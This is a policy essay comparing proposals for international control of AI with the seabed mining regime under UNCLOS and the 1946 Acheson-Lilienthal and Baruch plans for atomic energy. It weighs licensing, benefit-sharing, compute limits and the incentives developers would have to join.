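Most proposals for a joint AI project concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any work a person can. The 2025 paper recommends considering Intelsat as a model but does not claim that a joint project is desirable. MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

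*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more modest Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop AI for countries that the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk purchases.

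| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Frontier AI Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | United States 52%, eight other founders 15%, later buyers 23%, countries in good standing 10% | Member states together | A partnership of governments and companies |
| Votes | Governments, in proportion to shares | Left open | Left open |
| Private laboratories | Work as contractors; other large training runs need the project's approval | Must stop training above a compute limit, but may build narrow systems | Carry on, and can sell the partnership access to their models |
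| Benefits | Profits for shareholders; cheap, restricted access for cooperative non-members | Shared among members, beginning with scientific discoveries | Affordable access, education and infrastructure |

MacAskill's proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Most questions would be settled by a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these decisions but would need five other founders to pass one.

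A country would be in good standing if it stayed out of frontier training and did not attack members. Half of the 10% set aside for such countries would be divided equally among them and half by population. If the project made $100 billion a year and every country qualified, the 10% share would be $10 billion, or about $1.20 per person. That is a small sum for most people, but the total is much more than a levy at the Cali Fund's rate would raise from OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Countries not in good standing would get nothing and lose all AI-related trade.

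MAGIC would share its benefits more widely among its members, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not give a formula for doing so, and they leave political feasibility aside. They suggested banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations outside MAGIC. MacAskill's draft, little more than two years later, sets the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times as high. Both proposals allow the limit to change, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect theirs to fall as better methods make smaller training runs more dangerous.

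The Collaborative needs no ban, so it would be the easiest to start. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, doubt that access to AI would do much for people who lack reliable internet connections or training. They question whether providing it would be a better use of money than other development programmes.

### Objections to a joint project

Private companies already lead in AI. The US government developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas companies own almost all the specialised chips used for AI, as Forethought acknowledges. The usual answer to this problem is that governments can hire the companies. Intelsat successfully hired private contractors, and MacAskill suggests contracting Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and paying for training runs three or ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt.

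This deals with the lack of expertise in government, but a company might still refuse. When Congress set up COMSAT, AT&T had only plans for a satellite network, and telephone companies received half of COMSAT's shares. An AI developer would have to give up a business that already has customers, and would presumably want far more in return. MacAskill would let companies buy non-voting shares. Governments that mainly want a share of the profits could more easily buy shares in existing developers, though this would give them little control over what the companies build.

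Bureaucracy is another worry, which MacAskill shares. Intelsat achieved global coverage five years after its founding, while the Enterprise still has two staff 32 years after the 1994 Agreement. The difference probably has less to do with international management than with who wanted each project to succeed. Intelsat's richest member wanted the system quickly, while the states best able to finance the Enterprise did not want to do so.

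A single project would also concentrate power, though not necessarily more than the alternatives would. Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to lead to dictatorship than a project run by the US government alone, because each member will demand protection against the others. In MacAskill's design, half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds.

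These safeguards would help, but a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a government that seized the building while the model was running might be able to copy them. The promise to renegotiate is also less reassuring than it was in 1964, when everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If the lead in AI grew instead, the allies would have less bargaining power when they renegotiated.

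A monopoly looks worse than several regulated companies on concentration of power, which MacAskill lists among his main hesitations. Competition eventually forced Intelsat to cut its prices, but an AI monopoly protected by law would not face that pressure. It would also decide whether outsiders could train large models, so it would be judging its own potential competitors. UNCLOS partly avoids this problem by making the Enterprise apply to the Council for approval like any other miner.

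The risk of leaks is harder to assess. More member countries means more people with access, and a stolen model could not be recovered. Hausenloy and colleagues would disconnect the laboratory's sensitive systems from the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and vet them strictly. They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the bomb's design. A better argument is that one project would have fewer points of entry to guard than several competing companies.

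Members need not all have the same access. Hausenloy and colleagues would invite every country to join the ban but admit far fewer people to the most sensitive research. MacAskill would offer other countries supervised use of the models and keep the weights with the founders. Ho and colleagues warn that withholding the weights may not be enough to protect a widely used model, since competitors can imitate it by studying its answers.

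Secrecy inside the project would matter much less if someone outside it could build an equally powerful model. Both MAGIC and MacAskill's project therefore depend on governments stopping large training runs elsewhere. An authority that developed AI itself would need to find and stop unauthorised developers just as much as a licensing authority would.

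## States and companies that stay outside

An authority can stop an unlicensed developer only if some government has agreed to help. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. A treaty binds states, and each state must then bind its own companies through its own laws. A company whose home country has not joined is therefore subject only to that country's laws, unless it needs something from another country.

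Customary international law binds even states that have signed no treaty. A rule can become customary if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it, though a state that objects persistently while the rule is forming is usually exempt. Much of UNCLOS has become customary law, and the United States relies on its navigation rules without having joined. The main legal question between the United States and the Authority's members is whether the seabed rules have become customary too.

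The Authority's members have not all accepted the same terms. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 155 of the 172 members have joined the 1994 Agreement, which revised UNCLOS. The other 17 have formally accepted only the original convention, although they take part in an Authority that works under the revision.

### The 1980 Act

In June 1980, while states were still negotiating UNCLOS, the US Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. American companies and their foreign partners had been exploring the Pacific for years and wanted legal protection before they spent more. The Act allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license Americans to explore the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and to issue permits for commercial mining there. Under the Act, the United States claims authority over its own citizens and companies but no sovereignty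 over the seabed.

Congress meant the Act to be temporary. According to *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, a blog post from the Arctic University of Norway, one of its purposes was to "encourage the successful conclusion of a comprehensive Law of the Sea Treaty" that would define the common heritage principle in law. Congress prohibited commercial mining before 1988 to give the negotiators time. It also taxed future miners 0.75% of the value of their metal and reserved the money for sharing under the eventual treaty. The tax expired in 1990 without raising anything.

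Congress could bar other Americans from mining a site it had licensed, but it had no power to bar a German ship. The mining states partly solved this problem by respecting one another's licences. West Germany, Britain, France and Japan passed similar laws between 1980 and 1982. In 1984 they joined the United States, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands in signing a Provisional Understanding, in which each country promised not to license a site that another had already licensed. NOAA issued four exploration licences that year.

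The eight governments had given their miners much of what the Authority would later offer, without the royalties or the Enterprise. But the Soviet Union, China and India were outside the arrangement, so it did not bind their ships. France and Japan hedged by signing UNCLOS as well. Nobody mined commercially under the national laws, probably mainly because metal prices were low for much of the 1980s. The period therefore does not show whether banks would have accepted a title that only eight governments had promised to respect.

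### What the 1994 Agreement gave up

States adopted UNCLOS in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. President Reagan accepted most of the treaty but rejected Part XI. By November 1993 sixty states had ratified UNCLOS, which brought it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The Authority was about to open without the governments whose companies could mine the seabed or those that could pay most of its budget. The industrialised states wanted the rest of UNCLOS, so both sides had a reason to renegotiate.

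The concessions included ending mandatory technology sales and compulsory funding for the Enterprise. The table lists the other main ones.

| | UNCLOS in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A ceiling tied to growth in the world's nickel consumption | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Later amendments to the seabed regime | After a review, three-quarters of the members could impose changes on the rest | No such power |
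| Council seats | One for the largest consumer of the minerals | One for the state with the largest economy in 1994, if it joins |
| Council votes on matters of substance | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus still required for the most important matters; two-thirds for most others, which a majority of any voting chamber can also block |
| Contractor's fixed fee | $1 million a year from the start of the contract | No such fee during exploration |

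The production ceiling was meant to protect countries that mine on land. Once the first seabed mine had opened, seabed miners together could supply at most 60% of the growth in world nickel consumption. A company might therefore have spent heavily on exploration and then found that earlier applicants had used up the quota.

The amendment rule was a particular problem for the United States. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but under the 1982 text other countries could have changed the seabed regime without another Senate vote.

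Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia had joined by 1997. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, and President Clinton sent it and UNCLOS to the Senate, which has never voted on either. Presidents George W. Bush and Obama also supported joining. In 2012, 34 senators announced their opposition, just enough to prevent a two-thirds majority. Their objections included paying royalties to an international body.

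The bargain was still a success by most measures, since it turned a treaty of mostly poor countries into one that almost every state has joined. But the concessions took effect whether or not the United States ratified. The United States still has a seat reserved on the Council, and when the Assembly elected Italy to Group A in July 2026, the understanding was that Italy would step aside if the United States joined. Negotiators of an AI treaty could make concessions to a reluctant power conditional on its ratification. They would also have to remember that the government they were bargaining with might not control its legislature.

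### The Metals Company's American route

For most of the next three decades, the 1980 Act had little practical importance. In March 2025, near the end of the Council's meeting in Kingston, delegates learned that The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of the contractors NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, planned to apply under the Act for permission to mine. Secretary-General Carvalho warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

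On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, to speed up licences and permits in American waters and beyond national jurisdiction. The order also called for a joint assessment of a "seabed benefit-sharing mechanism". When The Metals Company revised its agreement with Nauru, Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reported that the company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, welcomed this call. The American route therefore does not necessarily rule out sharing benefits, but it would let the United States and the company choose whom to share them with.

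The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied within days of the order. Others followed, and a NOAA official counted more than ten applications by late January 2026, according to UiT. TMC USA later combined its requests for an exploration licence and a mining permit, and NOAA published the combined application in August, according to the company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026).

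The Authority responded with an inquiry into its own contractors. In July 2025 the Council asked for information from any contractor at risk of breaching its contract, including its duty to act within the framework of UNCLOS. All 21 contractors denied being at risk, but the Legal and Technical Commission then identified two that needed specific attention. On 16 March 2026 NORI received three questions, which ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reproduces: whether it had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside UNCLOS, whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights under the contract, and whether it had shared exploration data with anyone outside the contract.

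Greenpeace told the Council in July that data NORI had collected under its contract with the Authority directly informed TMC USA's applications. If that is right, the exclusive licence NORI received from the Authority helped TMC USA prepare to mine without the Authority's approval.

NORI did not answer the questions by the 31 May deadline. In April it had asked the Commission to explain the legal basis for the questions and the procedure it would follow. The chair replied that the Commission was not in session and that she could not speak for it on her own. On 5 June NORI took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), and Tonga Offshore Mining brought a parallel case. These were the Chamber's first contentious cases.

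### The orders of July 2026

NORI asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until it had decided the case. The Authority replied that NORI faced no imminent and irreparable harm, and promised to treat NORI's application for a contract extension separately and fairly. The Chamber cannot review how the Authority uses its discretion, but it held that it could probably review whether the Authority had followed due process.

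The request nearly worked against NORI, whose 15-year contract was due to expire on 22 July. On 29 June the Chamber's president told both sides to avoid any step that might undermine its eventual order. As a precaution, the Authority's lawyers advised the Commission to stop considering NORI's extension. NORI then had to explain that it wanted the extension considered, and the Commission resumed work on it.

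On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and the extension, and to explain its procedure and questions so that NORI could give a meaningful answer. The Chamber also told both sides to cooperate and to report by 31 August. All the judges agreed, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026).

The Metals Company (2026) called the orders an important development for the rule of law, while the International Seabed Authority stressed in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that they did not prejudge the merits. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) points out that the Chamber let the inquiry continue but added procedural safeguards, which seems the fairest reading. NORI did not get the suspension it had asked for, but the Authority had sent a contractor serious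 questions without being able to explain them before the deadline, and a licensing body should expect to lose on that point.

Two days later the Council took up NORI's application to extend its contract to July 2031, and granted it that week. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and France, Germany and others said that approval would not limit what the Authority might do later. Granting the extension was probably legally correct, since the inquiry had not found anything. But Greenpeace argued that The Metals Company's American plan relies on these contracts to keep rival claims off the sites. If so, the Authority is reserving the sites for a company that may mine them under an American permit.

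The Assembly then considered whether to ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion. Carvalho's draft request had three questions. The first was whether the ban on appropriating the Area has become customary law, and the other two concerned members' duty not to recognise claims to the Area or to minerals from it. Russia supported the request. China supported it in principle and wanted to add a question about whether a state outside UNCLOS breaks international law by acting alone. Many others, including the African Group, wanted more discussion of the questions. Australia observed that members had not yet considered whether they needed an opinion.

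They agreed only that Malta would help them draft questions before the 2027 session. Their caution is understandable, because if the Chamber answered no to the first question, the United States would have its best legal argument yet. But as Romania noted, members already have duties under UNCLOS and should not use the proceedings as an excuse to neglect them.

### The lawsuit and the permit

The next challenge came on 30 September 2026, when two conservation groups sued NOAA in Hawaii for certifying TMC USA's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) sets out their complaint that NOAA withheld documents the public had a right to see, including studies of the proposed work's effects. The suit concerns procedure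 under the 1980 Act, so a win for the groups might delay the company without settling any question about the common heritage principle.

On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by 5 December. On 4 December Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), another Canadian firm, announced that NOAA considered its own exploration application fully compliant. The American delegation in Kingston had explained in July that this status means an application contains the required information, not that the government will approve it.

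### The legal case on each side

The United States holds that Part XI is a contract that binds only the states that joined it. On this view, anyone could take nodules from the deep seabed before UNCLOS as part of the freedom of the high seas, much as anyone could fish there, and a contract among other states cannot remove that freedom. The United States can add that it has objected to Part XI since 1982, so it would be exempt as a persistent objector even if the rules had become customary law for everyone else.

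The Authority's members answer that nobody may appropriate the Area, including states that have not joined UNCLOS. They can cite the 1970 declaration, which the United States voted for, and point out that nearly every state now belongs to the regime. They can also cite the 1980 Act, in which Congress endorsed the common heritage principle. But Congress wanted a treaty to give the principle a "legal definition", which suggests that it did not think the principle was binding yet.

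The American case seems strong on royalties and procedure. It is hard to see how customary law could oblige a state to send applications to an authority in Kingston that it never agreed to set up. The case is much weaker on exclusivity. Everyone shares the freedom to gather nodules, so a company with only an American permit has no obvious right to object if a Chinese ship mines the same field.

Another argument does not depend on the dispute over custom. Article 139 of UNCLOS requires each member to ensure that its own companies follow the seabed rules, and, as UiT points out, this duty also covers foreign companies that the member or its nationals effectively control. TMC USA is American, but its parent is Canadian, and Canada has joined UNCLOS. The American applicants also rely on foreign partners for technology they lack. One applicant, American Deep Sea Minerals, listed four suitable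 ships, all flagged in the Bahamas, the Cook Islands or New Zealand. The Metals Company works with Allseas, an offshore engineering firm with links to Switzerland and the Netherlands.

The members could therefore make mining under the 1980 Act very difficult without the United States agreeing to anything. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Chamber explained that article 139 requires states to do their utmost, through laws and enforcement, but not to guarantee the result. Most members have not begun to write this duty into their own laws. The Chamber also held that carrying minerals to shore and processing them on land are not "activities in the Area", so a refinery in a member state might escape article 139. Article 137 would still require the state to refuse to recognise the miner's title.

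UiT doubts that finishing the exploitation regulations would change the US government's position, or that refusing to extend the contracts would necessarily stop the project. That is a reasonable view of the present administration, but a company's decision depends on what a licence costs, how soon it is available and what it protects against.

### What a licence is worth to a miner

The imaginary mine has annual sales of $1.5 billion and costs of $1.2 billion. With a licence from the Authority, the company pays a 6% royalty of $90 million and keeps $210 million. Under national law it pays no royalty, but it may lose some sales if a customer refuses the metal, a port turns away its ship or a court seizes a cargo. For simplicity, these figures exclude taxes.

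| Average share of sales lost under national law | Profit with the Authority's licence | Profit under national law |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $210 million | $300 million |
| 2% | $210 million | $270 million |
| 6% | $210 million | $210 million |
| 10% | $210 million | $150 million |

If *S* is sales, *C* is costs, *r* is the royalty rate and *p* is the expected share of sales lost under the national permit, the licence yields (1 − *r*)*S* − *C* and the permit yields (1 − *p*)*S* − *C*. The company should take the licence if *p* is greater than *r*, and the two options are equal if *p* equals *r*. This assumes that the company has already paid its costs when it loses a sale, which is roughly true of a cargo of nodules.

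Delay makes the licence less attractive. If the company could start now under national law but had to wait three years for the Authority, a discount rate of 10% a year would reduce the value of the $210 million to about $158 million a year. The company would then accept an expected loss of up to 9.5% of sales before it preferred the licence. At present the Authority cannot offer a mining licence on any terms, so a company that wants to mine soon has no such licence to compare with the national route.

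Financing has the opposite effect. If lenders charged two percentage points more on a $2 billion loan because they distrusted the American permit, the company would pay an extra $40 million a year in interest. It would then prefer an immediately available licence if it expected to lose more than 3.3% of its sales.

The Authority's members cannot do much about the price of nickel, but they can influence *p*. Each government raises the risk when it closes its ports to unlicensed metal or forbids its firms to help. Members can also reduce *r* or the delay, which is roughly what the 1994 Agreement did for costs. But a single country willing to process the metal can offer the company a way around the other countries' restrictions.

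"Secure title" is also somewhat inaccurate, because a contractor gets only an exclusive right to work a site on terms the Authority sets. ITLOS said in the July order that a contractor "acquires no independent legal title to the resources of the Area". The right is still valuable, since every member has promised to respect it, but the Authority can suspend or end a contract for serious breaches. The Metals Company has so far avoided choosing between its contracts with the Authority and an American permit, because its subsidiaries keep the contracts while TMC USA applies in Washington.

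### What an AI authority could sell

Some seabed miners do not need the Authority's protection. In November 2026 the Trump administration awarded its first leases for deep-sea mineral exploration in federal waters. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), or about 19 cents an acre. It had no reason to apply to the Authority, because the United States has jurisdiction over these waters and can grant exclusive rights itself. Environmentalists have promised to fight the deal.

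AI developers are in much the same position as that company. A developer in California already owns its chips and model weights under American law, and American courts will protect them. An international licence would add nothing to its title to them. In the miner's calculation, *p* is close to zero, so any levy would make joining a bad deal.

An AI authority would therefore need to offer something else, most obviously access to foreign markets. Suppose a developer has annual sales of $10 billion and spends half of that on the computing needed to serve its customers. A 6% levy on all its sales would cost $600 million. If it refused to pay, it would lose its sales in the member states' markets but save the half it spends on serving those customers. Paying would therefore leave it better off only if those markets made up more than 12% of its sales.

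The calculation changes if the authority charges only for sales within its member countries. If members bought $2 billion of the developer's services, the levy would be $120 million and the profit at stake $1 billion, so the developer would almost certainly pay. Members could charge this levy without the developer's home government taking part, much as Britain taxes large search engines. They would gain some revenue and a say over the products sold to their citizens, but they would have much less influence over a dangerous training run in a country that had not joined.

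A powerful home government may also retaliate. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. A larger group of countries would be harder to intimidate, but each member would be tempted to exempt the best models, because its firms and hospitals would suffer without them. Seabed nickel is easier to refuse when countries can buy the same metal from other sellers.

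Chips would be a more powerful incentive, since a developer cannot train a frontier model without them. But the authority could withhold them only if the governments of the main suppliers took part. The United States is the state most likely to stay outside, and it has considerable control over the supply. The Netherlands and Japan, both American allies, also make equipment essential for making chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, is not a member of the United Nations and might not be able to join a UN treaty.

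An authority might also appeal to a developer that sells in a hundred countries, which would probably prefer one safety approval to a hundred different ones and might accept a modest fee to get it. Licensing could help a company that wants to test a model for longer but is afraid of falling behind, because imposing the same delay on everyone would remove that fear. Exclusive title is useful to a miner even if some states stay out, but this reassurance quickly loses its value if a leading competitor is not bound by the delay.

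### Where governments stood in late 2026

The two governments that host most frontier developers were not offering to put them under an international licence. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, disclaims mandatory licensing even within the United States. In September 2026 the White House reached an agreement with AI executives. Such an agreement can be made quickly because it needs no other state's consent, but for the same reason it gives other states no right to enforce it.

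The United States does work with other countries on the supply chain. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership with Japan, South Korea, Britain and others that covers everything from minerals to chips and data centres. It resembles the Provisional Understanding of 1984 more than the Authority, because a small group of states with the relevant technology coordinates its policies, leaves out its main competitor and has no duty to share the proceeds with everyone else.

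China has proposed a more inclusive body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025. Chinese officials have emphasised coordinating rules and helping developing countries to use AI. Poorer states may find that more attractive than a supply-chain partnership they cannot join, but it is much less than giving foreigners a veto over Chinese developers. An organisation without the United States would also have a worse version of the Authority's problem, because American companies already lead in AI, whereas nobody yet leads in commercial seabed mining.

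The United Nations has the broadest membership but the least power over developers. In 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lets governments, companies and researchers discuss AI but cannot adopt binding rules. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to deliver it.

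A year is very little time compared with how long the seabed negotiations took. Even the 1994 Agreement, which only revised an existing text, took four years of consultations, although the Cold War had ended and nobody was making money from seabed mining. Governments can move faster when they are frightened, and AI may frighten them more than seabed mining did. But a framework that both the United States and China would sign within a year would probably set common standards or require them to share information about accidents, leaving licensing for later negotiations.

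## Licensing a dangerous technology: the atomic authority proposed in 1946

Unlike the seabed, AI is a technology that developers can take to any country with enough chips and electricity. Governments came closest to putting such a technology under an international licensing body in 1946, when the United States proposed one for atomic energy.

The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy in November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to achieve it. To prepare the American position, the State Department appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After about seven weeks they completed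 *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee supervised the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously rejected it as the main safeguard. A country that wants atomic power needs much the same mines, plants and reactors as one that wants bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its uranium. By one estimate, a single nationally run uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as accounts. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want such a job, and thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind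 the people they inspected.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the dangerous parts of the industry. Suppose an inspector finds a government running a uranium mine. If governments may mine for peaceful purposes, she has to follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor to see whether any goes missing. If only the atomic authority may mine uranium, the mine itself is a violation, and other governments can react before anyone has built a bomb. The atomic authority's staff would also understand the technology because they would be running it. The International Seabed Authority lacks this advantage because it has never mined.

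### What the atomic authority would own and what it would license

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped someone get the raw material, turn it into plutonium or enriched uranium, or make a weapon from either. They called an activity safe if, with little supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever its operators wanted.

| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
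|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Atomic authority only | Supplies the raw material for every bomb |
| Enriching uranium or making plutonium | Atomic authority only | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Atomic authority only | Dangerous, but the staff must know what to look for |
| Small research reactors | Countries with a licence | Too little material for a bomb |
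| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Countries with a licence and frequent visits | Making a few bombs from the fuel would take two or three years |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Anyone | No use in a bomb |

Denatured fuel contains an added substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs but leaves it usable in a reactor. A government that wanted a reactor would submit the design for approval, then receive a licence and a lease on the fuel. The lease would give the atomic authority's staff a right to visit. The government would deal with its own companies, much as a sponsoring state does on the seabed. The licences would be non-exclusive permits, because one country's reactor would not stop another country from building one.

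Making the fuel would generate a lot of power, so the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the authority's own plants. They wanted to spread those plants around the world. This would share out the electricity and provide some protection against seizure, because a government that seized the plants on its territory would know that its rivals had similar plants on theirs.

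Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. By April 1946 the Manhattan Project's head, General Leslie Groves, had asked a group of its scientists to assess how much safety denaturing provided, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Most power reactors now run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, but in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The consultants had at least expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to change, and wanted the atomic authority to keep revising it.

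### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme, but in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he added punishments that no country could veto. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block sanctions against itself. Baruch argued that a government might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the atomic authority's plants, which left no time for a long debate.

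The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only after the system of control and punishment was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons, then destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported him telling a committee in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council could impose any sanctions. The Soviet Union could have vetoed those sanctions.

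Each side's plan left the other exposed if the agreement collapsed halfway. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to show foreigners its uranium deposits and hand over its mines while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some, although the Americans would have kept the plants and the knowledge to make more. The consultants had expressly required that a country such as the United States still be relatively secure if their plan failed, and Soviet diplomats understandably wanted the same for their country.

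The commission adopted the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), reporting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. That made a deal look closer than it was, since the American and Soviet governments still disagreed about who would disarm first. The General Assembly approved the control plan in 1948, but the Soviet Union kept returning to its 1946 proposals, as a delegate complained in a later United Nations debate. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

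### Why the plan failed

One explanation blames Baruch for the Soviet refusal. Acheson complained in his memoirs that Baruch's promise of swift punishment added nothing to the treaty and almost guaranteed that the Soviet Union would reject it. He had a point, because punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war, with or without a vote.

A second explanation is that the risk was too great for both governments. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the United States was demobilising its army and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and was already working as fast as it could on a bomb. It also had reason to distrust majority decisions in a commission where it could count on only one other vote out of twelve.

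Other historians doubt that the leaders wanted an agreement. Soviet papers collected in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical schemes can attract broad support when people fear for their survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". It also stresses the role of secrecy.

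The Soviet papers suggest that gentler wording on the veto probably would not have saved the plan. Even with a more willing Soviet government, the two sides would have had to settle who went first, and the United States would have had to do so without knowing whether the Soviets were sincere.

### What came instead

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much smaller job than the authority proposed in 1946. Governments declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that none has gone missing. The agency does not own mines or enrichment plants, and it licenses no one, since national regulators license reactors. Many people have called for an "IAEA for AI", but it would not be a licensing body unless governments gave it powers that the IAEA lacks.

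Most of the IAEA's work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, with help in developing it, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. This is a kind of benefit-sharing, but countries receive technology instead of money, and they receive it for forgoing nuclear weapons, not as common owners of a resource.

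The treaty has about 190 parties, and only five countries outside the original group are known or believed to have built nuclear weapons. One of them, South Africa, later gave up its weapons. That is a better record than many people expected in the 1960s. The great powers probably deserve much of the credit, because they protected allies that stayed within the treaty and threatened countries that did not.

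The consultants' objection to inspection still applies. An NPT member may legally run an enrichment plant, so inspectors have to establish what it is for, as in the long dispute over Iran's programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who were checking the material it had declared. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but the five powers that may keep their weapons each have a veto there.

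### How far AI resembles atomic energy

**A scarce input.** Every bomb needs uranium, or plutonium made from it, and a frontier model needs advanced chips. Chips may be easier to monitor because few companies supply them. But physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, whereas better methods and hardware keep reducing what a developer needs to build a given model. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), which compares AI with nuclear weapons, puts the cost of a large training run at about $100 million. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost $1 million after four years. Controlling chips could therefore delay the spread of a particular ability, but probably not prevent it.

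In 1946 the US government owned the American bomb plants, so it could have offered them to an international body without buying out a private industry. Private companies own most frontier AI, but that may help a licensing body. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that firms must obey the law in a way that states need not, and that even countries with no leading developers can fine those firms heavily. They expect governments to take more control of AI as it becomes militarily important, which would remove this advantage.

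An audit may reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but a thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves nothing missing. Disclosure is also riskier with AI. An AI tool for breaking into computers may stop working once the other side knows which flaws it uses, whereas a government can let inspectors count its warheads without making them less powerful.

Leasing denatured fuel to a country is fairly similar to offering supervised access to a model on the developer's servers. But the fuel was supposed to be safe even if the country kept it, whereas access to a model is safe only while the developer keeps control.

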